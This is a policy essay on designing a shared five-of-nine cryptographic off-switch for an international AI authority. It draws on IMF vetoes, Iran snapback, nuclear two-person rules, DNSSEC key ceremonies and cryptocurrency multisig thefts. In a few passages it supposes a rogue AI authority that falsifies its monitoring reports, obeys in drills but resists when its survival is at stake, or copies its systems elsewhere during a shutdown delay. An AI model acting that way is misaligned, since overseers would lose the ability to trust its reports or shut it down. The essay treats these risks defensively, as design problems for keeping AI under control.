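The IMF's current attempt to raise its quotas shows how a veto can operate without anyone deciding to use it. The IMF (2023) reported that governors with 92.86 per cent of the voting power approved a 50 per cent increase in December 2023. The United States must have been among them, because the remaining votes came to less than half of its share. But the increase takes effect only after members with 85 per cent of the quotas consent in writing. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*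 (2025) reports that 132 members with 72.78 per cent of the quotas had consented by 29 October 2025, and the United States was not among them.

In April 2026 the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, still hoped that the US Congress would give its approval that year, according to Reuters' *IMF's Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure 'scary' lending firepower* (2026). In May the IMF extended the deadline again, to 15 November 2026. A 2010 package of reforms, which also needed 85 per cent, did not meet its last conditions until January 2016. By then 149 members with 94.04 per cent of the votes had accepted its main amendment, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* (2017).

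A government that wanted to shut down the AI authority could be delayed for months if it needed its legislature's consent before using its key, which would have the same effect as a refusal. Each member state should therefore decide in advance who may use its key, and pass any necessary laws when it joins.

Vetoes are also hard to take back. Boston University calculates that applying the IMF's current quota formula strictly would cut the American share of the votes to 13.99 per cent and end the country's veto, but considers this unachievable in negotiations. Changing the formula takes 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States can block that too. If the founders give a major power a veto over shutdown to persuade it to join, they should expect the veto to last as long as the authority.

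### Snapback in the Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a trigger that a single state could pull. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and inspections, and in return the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. The diplomats knew that Russia or China might later veto any attempt to bring the sanctions back. They solved this with a procedure known as *snapback*, which Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, describes:

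1. Any participant in the deal notifies the Security Council that another participant is seriously failing to keep its commitments.
2. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that continues the sanctions relief.
3. If it does not, the old sanctions return automatically.

Any of the Council's five permanent members could end the sanctions relief by vetoing a resolution to continue it. Russia and China could therefore no longer use their vetoes to protect Iran. The designers evidently feared failing to punish Iran more than punishing it wrongly.

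The nine states could copy the first step without the veto. Any one of them could demand a vote of confidence in the authority, and its systems would stop unless five states signed to keep them running before a set deadline. A single state could then force the others to take a position but could not shut the systems down alone. The deadline would have to be much shorter than 30 days if the authority might already be out of control.

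Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, the Security Council failed to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief, and a second attempt failed a week later. The UN Secretariat considers the sanctions to have applied again since 27 September, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*.

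Russia, China and Iran say that snapback never took effect. They argue that the deal required the three European states to go through a joint commission and the foreign ministers first, and that the Europeans had not completed those steps. They also say the Europeans had broken their own commitments and so lost the right to complain. In their view, all the sanctions ended for good when the Council's resolution expired on 18 October 2025.

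The Europeans can point out that the paragraph on snapback mentions only the notice and the 30 days. But the deal is annexed to the same resolution, and Sedehi notes that the Europeans themselves once used the argument about unfinished steps against Iran.

The dispute has weakened the sanctions. The committee that supervises them can act only if no member objects, so Russia or China can stop it from adding names to the list, investigating violations or adopting an agenda. In June 2026 the Council had to vote on whether to hold a meeting about the committee's work. It agreed by 11 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, and at the meeting the permanent members disagreed about whether the sanctions existed.

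Sanctions work only if governments carry them out, so the two objectors could still resist after losing the vote. Properly built machines would stop as soon as they verified enough signatures. The argument about whether the states had the right to sign would still follow, and the authority's supporters could use it to demand an immediate restart.

The founders could limit such arguments by making a shutdown depend only on conditions that a machine can check, such as whether five states have signed or whether ten days have passed since one of them gave signed notice. If the treaty also requires that the states first negotiate in good faith, which a machine can't confirm, any government that opposes the shutdown can call it void.

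## Guarding, using and replacing the keys

A threshold of five protects the nine states only if at least five keys still work when they are needed. They may be needed decades after the states created them, when the first officials have retired and some of the governments have fallen. Suppose each key has a 5 per cent chance each year of getting lost or broken without anyone noticing. After ten years without checks, there is a 27 per cent chance that fewer than five still work. If the states test every key once a year and replace any that no longer work, the chance stays below about one in 30,000.

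### The two-person rule

American nuclear forces never leave one person alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch codes. Under the *two-person rule*, two authorised people must be present, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Both must have passed a screening programme that covers their health, conduct and reliability.

Equipment can help keep two keyholders independent. In the Minuteman launch centres of the Cold War, the crew kept its authentication codes in a safe with two padlocks, and each officer knew the combination to only one. The launch switches were too far apart for one person to turn both at once.

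These measures stop a lone officer who is deranged, bribed or careless, but not two officers who agree to break the rules or who both believe the same false order. They also don't prevent a bad order from the president, who alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons and needs nobody's consent. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, doubts that the people who pass on and carry out such an order would be a reliable check. Congressional testimony in 2017 left him with the impression that the military had no formal procedure for dealing with a president who insisted on the order.

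Wellerstein also gives the case for leaving the decision to one person. A nuclear crisis may allow only minutes, and an enemy might paralyse a group by killing a member whose agreement it needs. The nine states would usually have longer to decide, and because only five need to agree, they could lose some members and still act.

A single holder can also lose the codes. Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* recounts that Bill Clinton reportedly mislaid his for months. After the attempt on Ronald Reagan's life in 1981, hospital staff threw away the clothes that held his codes, and the FBI later recovered them from a rubbish bin. If nobody asks a key-holder to produce a key, it can be missing for a long time before anyone finds out.

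AI companies have adopted similar rules for *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy. In *Frontier Model Security* (2023), Anthropic recommended that no employee have standing access to critical systems. Employees should instead ask a colleague for temporary access and give a reason. Anthropic later listed two-party authorization for access to weights among the stricter security measures it introduced in May 2025. OpenAI wrote in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) that access to storage holding sensitive weights required approval from several people.

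At each company, the people who approve access all work for that company. The arrangement can stop one dishonest employee, but the company's management could presumably change it. The nine states need keys that the authority's management can't override. Each government could still apply the two-person rule to its own key, so that the key works only when two of its officials act together.

### Who holds the internet's root key

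The best-documented civilian example of shared key control protects the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. A set of extensions called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so computers can detect forged answers. The chain of signatures starts from one *root key*. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), part of the non-profit organisation ICANN, manages this key and uses it to sign the working keys of Verisign, the American company that signs the top-level directory day to day.

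IANA keeps copies of the root key at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. Each site has seven *crypto officers*, and any three of them can activate the key. Another seven people hold *recovery shares*, and five of these can restore the key from an encrypted backup if the equipment fails. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) bars anyone affiliated with ICANN or Verisign from either role. The 21 current holders come from 17 countries, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, and twelve more people serve as backups.

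A crypto officer carries an ordinary metal key, not part of the root key. The metal key opens a safe deposit box inside the site that contains a smart card. Every smart card has the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA prints in its public policy. The PIN resembles the eight zeros that the Strategic Air Command allegedly used for its missiles, but IANA relies on the locks, the cameras and the need for three officers to be present, not on the PIN, for protection.

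### A signing ceremony, step by step

IANA uses the root key about four times a year, at a public *key signing ceremony*:

1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends IANA a file with the public keys for the next quarter, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describes.
2. At least three crypto officers enter the site with IANA's staff and witnesses. They follow a published script and write down every departure from it.
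3. Staff open the safes and take out a laptop and a *hardware security module*, a tamper-resistant device that signs without revealing the private key. The officers unlock their boxes and take out their smart cards.
4. The officers insert their cards into the module one at a time, which activates the root key. Enough of them must stay in the room for as long as it is active.
5. The participants compare a digital fingerprint of the file with the one Verisign supplied, so that nobody can substitute another file. The module then signs it.
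6. Staff switch off the module, seal the equipment and cards in numbered bags that show any tampering, and lock them away again. Verisign receives the signatures.

Anyone can watch the ceremony online. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) covers the latest one, on 12 November 2026 in Culpeper, and provides the script, footage from three cameras, the laptop's operating system and the logs.

Small departures from the script are common. A crypto officer writing for LACNIC, the internet registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, said the 57th ceremony was the first without any departures in the officer's two years of service. Even so, IANA (2026) reported in June that auditors had found no exceptions for the sixteenth formal audit in a row.

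Each signature from the root key is valid for at most 21 days, and normally none may expire more than 180 days ahead. The arrangement therefore works like a permission that must be renewed regularly. If the ceremonies stopped, the signatures would run out within months, and computers that check them would reject answers from the DNS.

### The jammed safe and the pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, workers came to upgrade the locks on a safe, but it would not open. Davies, who runs IANA, recalls in *Root KSK Management in 2020* (2020) that the lock accepted the combination but the bolt did not move. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days, and the drilling set off the lock's defences against burglars. The staff had to finish before too many of the officers flew home. They held the ceremony on the evening of 15 February, just in time for one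 participant to catch a postponed flight to Australia, according to APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020).

Two months later, the pandemic kept the officers from travelling. Four of them sent their credentials to stand-ins in Los Angeles and took part by video. Everyone in the room worked for ICANN or its affiliate. They signed nine months of keys instead of the usual three, in case they could not meet again soon, and released the signatures in three-month portions. Davies says that scattering the holders around the world to prevent collusion is "your worst enemy" when recovering from such an emergency.

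IANA can also act without the officers. Under its *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025), staff may drill open the deposit boxes if the officers can't come and the signatures are about to expire. If staff can't reach either site, they may create a temporary root key on other equipment and publish it. They must film what they do and keep a record.

The crypto officers therefore can't veto anything for long, and are there mainly to make misuse visible. Davies says the design is mainly meant to prevent *undetected* access, because IANA can replace the root key once it knows that somebody has gained access to it. That is reasonable for an operator the public broadly trusts. But the nine states need a switch they can use against the operator, and an authority that could drill open their boxes could also keep out the officials who came to use them. Each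 state should therefore keep its key outside the authority's buildings.

### Replacing the root key

IANA created the first root key in 2010 and replaced it in October 2018, a year later than planned. Internet experts had agreed beforehand how much disruption would justify going back to the old key, and ICANN reported that the actual disruption was far below that level. IANA then planned to replace the key every three years, but the pandemic and a change of hardware delayed the next replacement until 2026.

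IANA first published the current key in January 2025, 21 months before relying on it. The computers that check DNS signatures can accept a new key automatically, but only after it has been visible to them for 30 days. This delay gives the experts time to notice a key that should not have been published. According to ICANN, more than 95 per cent of the computers that report their status had accepted the new key before the change.

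IANA switched keys on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned but that it was looking into reports of some affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. At the November ceremony, the officers signed one set of keys for going ahead, one for extending the current stage and two for backing out, according to the ceremony's logs, so IANA can reverse the change without calling an emergency meeting if it goes wrong.

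### An election lost with one key

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), whose members study these methods, had to annul its 2025 online election because a trustee lost his part of the decryption key, Schneier reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. Three trustees each held one part, and all three parts were needed to decrypt the result, so nobody could count the votes.

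The rule had a sensible purpose, which was to stop two trustees from secretly reading the votes or deciding the outcome. heise online's *WTF* comments that the cryptographers evidently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. According to Turner, the association adopted a 2-of-3 threshold and clearer written procedures for the rerun, and replaced the trustee, who had resigned.

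If each trustee has a 5 per cent chance of losing a key, a 3-of-3 rule fails 14 per cent of the time and a 2-of-3 rule fails 0.7 per cent of the time. But under the 2-of-3 rule, two dishonest trustees, rather than three, are enough to read the votes. The IACR could ask its members to vote again, but if a stop order needed all nine keys and one state had lost its key, the authority would have no off-switch.

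IANA takes more care over its recovery shares, though it rarely needs them. Each holder must prove once a year that they still have their share. If three of the seven shares were lost, the remaining four could not recover the root key, but as long as one hardware module still works, IANA can copy the key from it and issue new shares.

### When governments change

Only four of the original 21 holders of the root key's cards and shares still serve. When one leaves, IANA chooses a successor and arranges the handover, or has the deposit box drilled open, as it has done at least twice. The nine states have no higher authority to do this for them, and they may also disagree about who governs one of their members.

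An ordinary change of government should cause little trouble if the key belongs to an office rather than a person. The new officials receive new access codes. If they also want a new key, they can sign it with the old one. The machines can then wait 30 days before accepting the new key, as computers do with a new root key, while the old one stays valid.

If a state loses its key or its government falls, the other states have to authorize a new key. The number of signatures this requires matters because whoever can replace keys can take over the switch. Suppose a shutdown takes six keys but four states are enough to replace one. Those four could replace the other five keys with their own and then order anything they liked.

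Replacing a key should therefore take at least m signatures, the number for a shutdown. It should also take at least n − m + 1, the blocking number, or a group could make a shutdown impossible by replacing its opponents' keys. A group that meets both conditions can already order a shutdown and block one, so it gains no new power over the switch. For nine states:

| Signatures for a shutdown | Refusals that block it | Signatures to replace, suspend or add a key | Lost keys that make replacement impossible |
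|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

This also favors a threshold of five, which lets the states recover from four lost keys. With nine separate keys, the machines can enforce the rule by checking the signatures on each new list of keys. With a split key, enough existing holders must use their old shares to create new ones and then delete the old shares.

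Under a five-of-nine rule, the states could handle the main cases like this:

| Event | What happens to the key | Who authorizes it |
|---|---|---|
| Election or other regular change | The office keeps it and changes the access codes | The state itself |
| Coup | The machines ignore it until the states accept a government, which gets a new key | Five states |
| Break-up of a state | One successor, chosen by a rule in the treaty, gets a new key; the old one lapses | Five states confirm the successor |
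| Two rival governments | The last undisputed office keeps it, unless the states suspend it | Five states, for a suspension |
| Suspension of a member | The machines ignore it until the suspension ends | Five states |
| Admission of a member | The machines add a new key and apply a new threshold fixed in the treaty | Five states |

International organisations have handled such cases inconsistently. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia took over its seat at the United Nations within days. Yugoslavia broke up at about the same time, but the General Assembly refused to let the remaining state continue the old membership, and that state joined as a new member in 2000. After Myanmar's army seized power in 2021, the UN put off deciding whose ambassador to accept, so the ousted government's ambassador stayed. A similar dispute over a key would be more serious, because the wrong holder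 could help to switch off an AI system.

The states need not rush to suspend a stolen key, because one key can't order anything when orders need five signatures. An emergency power to suspend keys without the usual five signatures would let the authority's allies suspend its critics' keys. A government can also protect itself by splitting its key among three offices, one in an embassy abroad, and requiring two to sign, so that plotters who captured one office couldn't use the key.

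Suspending a member has the same effect as its key going offline. It becomes easier for the remaining members to block a stop order or end a running permission. If a tenth state joins, the founders must choose whether to keep the number of signatures needed for a shutdown or the number of refusals needed to block one. If a shutdown still takes five signatures, blocking it takes six refusals instead of five. If blocking still takes five refusals, a shutdown takes six signatures.

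### Testing the switch

IANA uses its crypto officers' cards four times a year, so it tends to find faults before they do much harm. The states would hope never to use their off-switch, so they would have to test it to find faults.

The states could test the shutdown at one of the authority's five data centres every three months, while the other four took over its work, so that each centre was tested every 15 months. They would use their real keys to sign a real shutdown order that named only that centre and expired the same day, so that nobody could reuse it. A special test mode would be safer, but it might work even when the real switch did not.

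The states should agree beforehand what counts as failure, as the internet experts did in 2018. With a threshold of five, a drill might fail if:

- fewer than seven valid signatures arrive within six hours, since a real emergency might find two of those states offline;
- any of the authority's programs in the centre is still running ten minutes after the fifth valid signature;
- the centre stops for an order with four valid signatures and a forged one;
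- the centre restarts before the states allow it.

The third test checks that the switch does not work too easily. Some drills should use only the backup communications, and a state that misses two drills in a row should have to prove that it still has its key.

Even a perfect record of drills would leave considerable doubt. If the states held 20 drills in five years and all succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Drills also can't show whether governments would sign in a real dispute, or whether a rogue authority that obeys in tests would obey when its survival was at stake.

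### When more guards take less care

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards to a nuclear site can make it less secure. One of the new guards may be a thief. Each guard may also leave the work to the others, which Sagan calls *social shirking*, and managers who feel safer may take greater risks.

A later US Air Force incident fits his account. In August 2007, crews mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana. Several teams should have checked the missiles, yet for about 36 hours nobody noticed that the warheads were missing. Plain carelessness could also explain the error, but having several teams did not prevent it.

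Shirking can cancel the benefit of a second guard. Suppose one guard working alone misses 10 per cent of intruders. Two guards who are each as careful miss only 1 per cent. But if each relies on the other and misses 35 per cent, together they miss 12 per cent, which is worse than one careful guard.

The same could happen with the nine keys. If each state independently has a 10 per cent chance of signing an unjustified shutdown, a threshold of five signatures lets one through 0.09 per cent of the time. If governments sign more casually because four others must also agree, and each government's chance of signing rises to 30 per cent, the figure is 9.9 per cent, more than a hundred times higher. Raising the threshold to six might not help much if it made each government feel even less responsible.

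The states could use their drills to measure how carefully each government checks a request before signing it. Now and then, an inspector could send all nine governments a request with an obvious defect, such as evidence that contradicts the order or the name of the wrong data centre. Any government that signed would fail the test, and the inspector would tell the other eight. The order would have to name a machine built for the test, in case five governments signed and it took effect.

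## Guarding against collusion, coercion and deceived signers

Because a valid signature does not show how a government came to give it, a wrong order can go through, or a justified one fail, although every signature is genuine and nobody has broken the cryptography. This can happen in four ways:

- Key-holders secretly agree to misuse their keys, for example to shield a company that one of them is sheltering.
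- One party controls several keys that look separate.
- Someone bribes or threatens a key-holder to sign or to refuse.
- Honest key-holders approve something other than what they see on their screens.

The founders can plan for open alliances when they choose the threshold, but they cannot detect any of these four problems from a list of members. The best evidence about these problems comes from cryptocurrency companies, which protect large sums with m-of-n rules and attract very capable thieves.

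### Five keys within reach of one company

The games company Sky Mavis built Ronin, a blockchain (a shared digital ledger), for players of Axie Infinity. Ronin's "bridge" held money that players had moved onto it from elsewhere. According to Sky Mavis' *Community Alert*, each withdrawal required signatures from five of nine *validators*, computers that each held a key. On 23 March 2022, thieves forged two withdrawals and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a token worth about a dollar.

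Sky Mavis' *Back to Building* (2022) explains how the thieves got five signatures. The company ran four of the validators, and the thieves gained access to all four after tricking one employee. The fifth validator belonged to Axie DAO, a separate organisation. In November 2021, when Sky Mavis was struggling with a rush of users, Axie DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign certain transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, so the thieves were able to use it to get the fifth signature.

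Sky Mavis held four of the nine keys, the most one party can hold under a five-of-nine rule without being able to act alone. A forgotten permission gave it access to a fifth, so an attacker had to break into only one company.

Sky Mavis did not notice the theft for six days because it had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals. It then increased its validators from nine to eleven and set a long-term goal of more than a hundred. Extra keys help only if different organisations really control them and the signing threshold rises with the number of keys.

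### A false picture on the signers' screens

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept customers' money in an offline wallet that needed at least three signatures. On 21 February 2025, its staff signed what they thought was a routine transfer, and the exchange lost about $1.5 billion. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* traces the theft to Safe{Wallet}, the outside supplier whose software Bybit used to collect signatures. North Korean hackers had taken over a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer and altered the web page that customers saw, in a way that affected only Bybit.

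The page apparently showed the signers the transfer they intended, but the request sent to their signing devices gave the hackers control of the whole wallet. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) notes that a device could have displayed the differences, but only as data that people cannot easily read. Bybit had also approved a similar-looking request the month before. According to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM, the signers did not check the full details on the device.

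If three signers each had an independent 10 per cent chance of missing a fraud, all three would miss it one time in a thousand. But Bybit's signers relied on the same web page, so one deception worked on all of them.

Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit's wallet could do far more than Bybit needed. A simpler one would have let the devices describe each request in readable terms. The nine states could easily follow this advice, because an off-switch needs only a few orders. Each state's device could display a sentence such as "Stop data centre 3 until 1 May", generated from the data it was about to sign. Officials could then read the sentence to one another over a line the authority does not run. This would show them what the order does, but not whether the reasons for it are true.

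### Signatures that did not expire

Thieves used a similar deception in 2026 against Drift, a cryptocurrency trading platform. Any two of the five members of its security council could take administrative decisions, which took effect immediately. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) reconstructs the attack from public transaction records:

1. By 23 March, the attackers had misled two members into signing harmful transactions in advance. The transactions used a format that keeps a signature valid indefinitely.
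2. On 27 March, Drift changed the council's membership, which made those signatures useless.
3. By 30 March, the attackers had apparently obtained the signatures they needed from the new council.
4. On 1 April, they used them to take control of the platform, and emptied it with 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes.

Drift blamed "unauthorized or misrepresented transaction approvals", according to The Record's *Drift crypto platform confirms $280 million stolen in hack*. No key had been stolen. Drift's *Recovery Plan for Affected Users* (2026) later put the loss at $295 million and said that the security firm Mandiant had confirmed a North Korean link.

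For its relaunch, Drift promised separate devices for signing, a check of each transaction outside the main software, and a delay before critical decisions take effect. The nine states should also put an expiry date in every order and let a government withdraw its signature at any time before the order takes effect. Under the format the attackers used, a signer could not simply take a signature back.

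Governments may also be tempted to let software sign for them, especially if they have to renew a running permission every month. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) describes how thieves took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance in October 2026 without stealing its keys. Binance's automated systems signed transactions that the thieves had written.

### What the key-holders have in common

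In each of these cases, the m-of-n rule relied on the signatures being more independent than they were. A key depends on the people who use it, the company that built the device, the software that displays the order and the information behind the decision. If five key-holders share any of these, one failure can produce five signatures or five refusals.

The founders can treat a shared supplier like a bloc and allow it at most four of the nine keys. Two suppliers are therefore too few, because one of them would have to equip at least five states. Similar limits could apply elsewhere:

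| What key-holders might share | Countermeasure | Its limit |
|---|---|---|
| People, such as a contractor who staffs several signing offices | Each state uses and vets its own officials | A spy service can recruit officials in several states |
| Suppliers of signing devices | No supplier equips more than four states | Different brands may contain the same parts |
| Software that displays orders | Separate teams write at least three versions | An error in the common specification affects them all |
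| Information about the authority's conduct | States collect evidence through separate channels | The channels may lead back to one source |

### Why a holder may keep its share to itself

The thieves relied on people who signed too readily. Game theorists have studied the opposite problem, holders who withhold their shares. *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* (Halpern and Teague, 2004) assumes that each holder's first priority is to learn the secret and the second is for as few others as possible to learn it.

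Suppose any five of nine shares reveal the secret, and the holders decide simultaneously whether to publish theirs. A holder learns the secret if at least four others publish, whether or not she does. Publishing her share can only help others learn the secret. She therefore never gains by publishing and sometimes loses, so everyone stays silent.

Cooperation is fragile even after it starts. *Rational Secret Sharing over an Asynchronous Broadcast Channel with Information Theoretic Security* (2011) explains that if six holders publish, no single holder can change the result by dropping out. But if exactly five publish, each has a reason to drop out, because she would still know the secret and the other four would not.

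Exchanging shares over a fixed number of rounds does not solve this, as *Pseudo-Equilibria* (2025) notes. In the last round nobody has future cooperation to lose, so everyone withholds. The same reasoning then applies to the round before it, and so on back to the first. Halpern and Teague's remedy is to choose at random which round reveals the secret. Holders do not know that round in advance, and they stop if they catch someone withholding, so a cheat risks ending the exchange before learning anything. Dani, Movahedi and Saia (2012), in *Scalable Mechanisms for Rational Secret Sharing*, designed versions for large groups in which each holder sends very little data.

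These models fit a secret that is worth more when fewer people know it, which Desmedt and Slinko compare to a treasure map divided among pirates. A shutdown is different because one state's protection from a rogue authority does not reduce another's. The treasure-map problem could still arise if the nine keys also unlocked something valuable, such as a powerful AI model seized from a violator, so the founders should use separate arrangements for anything like that.

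The danger with a shutdown is that each government leaves the signing to others. In the earlier example, where each state gains 10 from a shutdown and loses 3 by signing, signing under a five-of-nine rule is worthwhile only if the chance that exactly four of the other eight sign is above 30 per cent. If the others sign independently and with equal probability, that chance peaks at 70/256, or 27 per cent, when each is 50 per cent likely to sign. A government that sees the others this way will not sign, although it would gain more than three times as much from the shutdown as it would lose by signing. If it thinks each of the others is 80 per cent likely to sign, the chance falls to 5 per cent and it has even less reason to sign.

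Promises to sign together would solve this, and the treaty could help by naming five states that must respond first to a shutdown request, with the duty rotating every six months. But a rogue authority would then know which states to threaten. The treaty also should not punish a government for refusing a request, since thinking the shutdown is a mistake is a good reason to refuse.

### Naming the signers or hiding them

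An *accountable* threshold signature reveals who signed, while a *private* one conceals both the signers and the number of signatures required, as *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (2023) explains.

Named signatures hold governments responsible and help investigators identify a stolen key, since a government can see that its key signed something it never approved. But they also let someone who has bribed or threatened a government check whether it complied. Many countries use secret ballots partly to prevent this kind of check. Desmedt and Slinko make a similar point about the Soviet Union, where they say two of three top officials had to activate their nuclear suitcases to launch a missile. They consider it paramount to conceal which officials took part in such a terrible decision.

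Secrecy protects nine states less well than it protects millions of voters. If five states signed a shutdown, an authority with no other information would put the chance that any given state had signed at 56 per cent. It might punish all nine, or only the governments that had criticised it.

In 2022, the cryptographers Dan Boneh and Chelsea Komlo proposed a compromise in which the public cannot see who signed, but anyone with a tracing key can find out. The nine states could split the tracing key among themselves, but no threshold would work well. Suppose five states sign an order. If tracing takes four shares of the key or fewer, the four states that did not sign can expose the signers, perhaps at the authority's request. If it takes five or more, the five signers can collude to prevent the tracing. An independent court could hold the tracing key instead and use it only after a year, or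 sooner if a government reported a theft, but the court would then need protection from the same thieves and threats.

Secrecy seems most useful for stop orders and for renewals of a running permission, where a published list of signers would also reveal who had refused. Approvals of a company's suspension should name their signers, because they use the authority's power rather than resist it. The nine separate keys that suit the data centres today reveal every signer to the machines, so signers could not be hidden until there is a trustworthy private signing scheme that resists quantum computers.

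### Governments that depend on others

A poor or small state might ask a powerful ally to supply its signing device, train its officials and maintain the equipment. The ally could end up controlling both states' keys, much as Sky Mavis controlled Axie DAO's. The treaty could forbid one state from operating another's key, and inspectors could check during drills that each government's own officials used its device. But inspectors would not be able to tell if the ally was privately telling the minister what to do.

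An ally that provides a state with aid or military protection can put pressure on it without any access to its key. The ally might threaten to withdraw troops, and the authority itself could threaten to withhold chip licences. The founders can reduce the authority's leverage by guaranteeing every member's existing licences for a year after any shutdown vote, provided the chips can run without the authority's cooperation. They have much less influence over an ally's troops, loans and trade. At most, they can avoid giving keys to several states that depend on the same protector.

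Shared intelligence can mislead several otherwise independent governments at once. Suppose five states always act on reports from the same intelligence service, and that service wrongly declares the authority rogue in 2 per cent of cases. Wrongful shutdowns then succeed at least 2 per cent of the time, more than twenty times as often as in the earlier example of nine independent states.

If the five states waited for a second, independent service with the same error rate to agree with the first, both would be wrong only 0.04 per cent of the time. But if each service detects a real danger 90 per cent of the time, both detect it only 81 per cent of the time, so the share of real dangers that the states miss would rise from 10 to 19 per cent.

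### When the authority supplies the evidence

The authority's own reports are the most dangerous shared source, because all nine states may rely on them. Its monitoring systems could report that they were working normally when they were not. They could also invent evidence against a company so that governments would approve its suspension. Even with perfectly secure keys, governments would then be acting on false information, as Bybit's signers did.

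The states therefore need evidence that does not pass through the authority. Chips could send their signed reports to servers in several capitals and to the authority at the same time. Inspectors could use the states' own instruments to measure electricity use and network traffic at the five data centres. These measurements might reveal unexpected activity, but they would show little about what a program is doing, and instruments inside the authority's buildings are open to tampering.

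Governments could also pick reports at random and compare the authority's version with the original from the chip. If the authority has falsified 10 per cent of its reports, a sample of 30 has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of the false ones. If it has falsified only one report in 10,000, the same sample has a 0.3 per cent chance of including it. Random checks are good at detecting widespread falsification, but any report that would justify a suspension or a shutdown needs its own investigation.

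Small states may lack the experts to do this and turn to a large ally, which brings back the problem of shared intelligence. A jointly funded technical office could help them, as long as it gave them the raw data as well as its conclusions. But the office's mistakes could mislead all of its clients.

### How long an order should wait

A delay between the last signature and an order taking effect gives deceived signers time to notice the fraud and withdraw. Drift had no such delay, but a service that the thieves used to move some of the money did, and it held up two transfers, worth roughly $5 million, until late July.

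A delay works only if somebody is watching. A two-day delay would not have saved the money stolen from Ronin, because nobody noticed the theft for six days. A public log that nobody can secretly alter could help by recording every order and its time. Journalists and outside experts could then raise the alarm too.

In an emergency, however, the delay gives a rogue authority time to copy its systems elsewhere or put pressure on the signers, and an entry in a public log would warn it. Suppose one order in twenty is fraudulent and would do 100 units of harm, and a two-day wait exposes half of these frauds. The delay then prevents an average of 2.5 units of harm per order. If waiting does 1 unit of harm whenever the order is genuine, it does an average of 0.95 units per order, so the delay is worthwhile. If a rogue authority can do 10 units of harm in those two days, the average rises to 9.5 and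 the delay does more harm than good.

The nine states could therefore require advance publication and a delay for orders that increase the authority's power or are hard to undo, such as replacing keys or restarting a system after a shutdown. A stop order with five signatures could take effect at once, appear in the log afterwards and lapse after a week unless five states confirmed it. Governments that had signed because of a false report could then decline to confirm it. But a violator would still have had up to a week without enforcement, which might be enough to finish a training run that was nearly complete.

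## Tying the keys to the machines

An order to stop the authority's monitoring systems, signed by five of the nine states, is only a few kilobytes of data. The systems keep running until a device in each of the five data centres checks the signatures and cuts off something the computers need.

### From signature to silence

A stop order takes effect in four steps:

1. Delivery: the governments send the signed order to every data centre by network, satellite or courier.
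2. Verification: a device at the centre counts the valid signatures. It also checks that the order names that centre, has not expired and does not repeat an old one.
3. Loss of function: the device withholds something the computers cannot work without, such as the key that decrypts the AI model, the links between the chips, or electricity.
4. Confirmation: the device sends the capitals a signed statement that the systems have stopped.

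| Step | What can break it | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The authority blocks the lines, or an attacker cuts them | Several independent routes, and a running permission that expires if no message arrives |
| Verification | Someone has changed the stored keys or the clock, or the checking program has a flaw | A small, separate device whose design every state can inspect |
| Loss of function | The computers can work without the device, or someone has wired around it | A device that all data must pass through, inside a protective enclosure |
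| Confirmation | Someone forges or suppresses the statement | Numbered statements, and the states' own measurements |

If delivery, verification and loss of function each work 99 per cent of the time at each of five data centres, and the faults are independent, all five centres will stop only 86 per cent of the time. One centre left running may be enough for a rogue system.

Without confirmation of a shutdown, the states could not tell why a data centre had stopped responding. Its machines may have shut down, or someone may have cut the cable while they kept running. A sharp fall in the centre's electricity use would be good supporting evidence of a shutdown.

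### A switch that its owner controls

OpenAI already runs a central system of this kind on its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks every research job that uses an AI model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of the models in training. To stop a job, they send its identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output, the software that runs the model finds that the job no longer has permission and refuses.

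The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking with Control Room at every request. If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. In effect, every job runs on a permission that lasts for seconds and must be continually renewed. The system covers all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models, and the company is extending it to other research.

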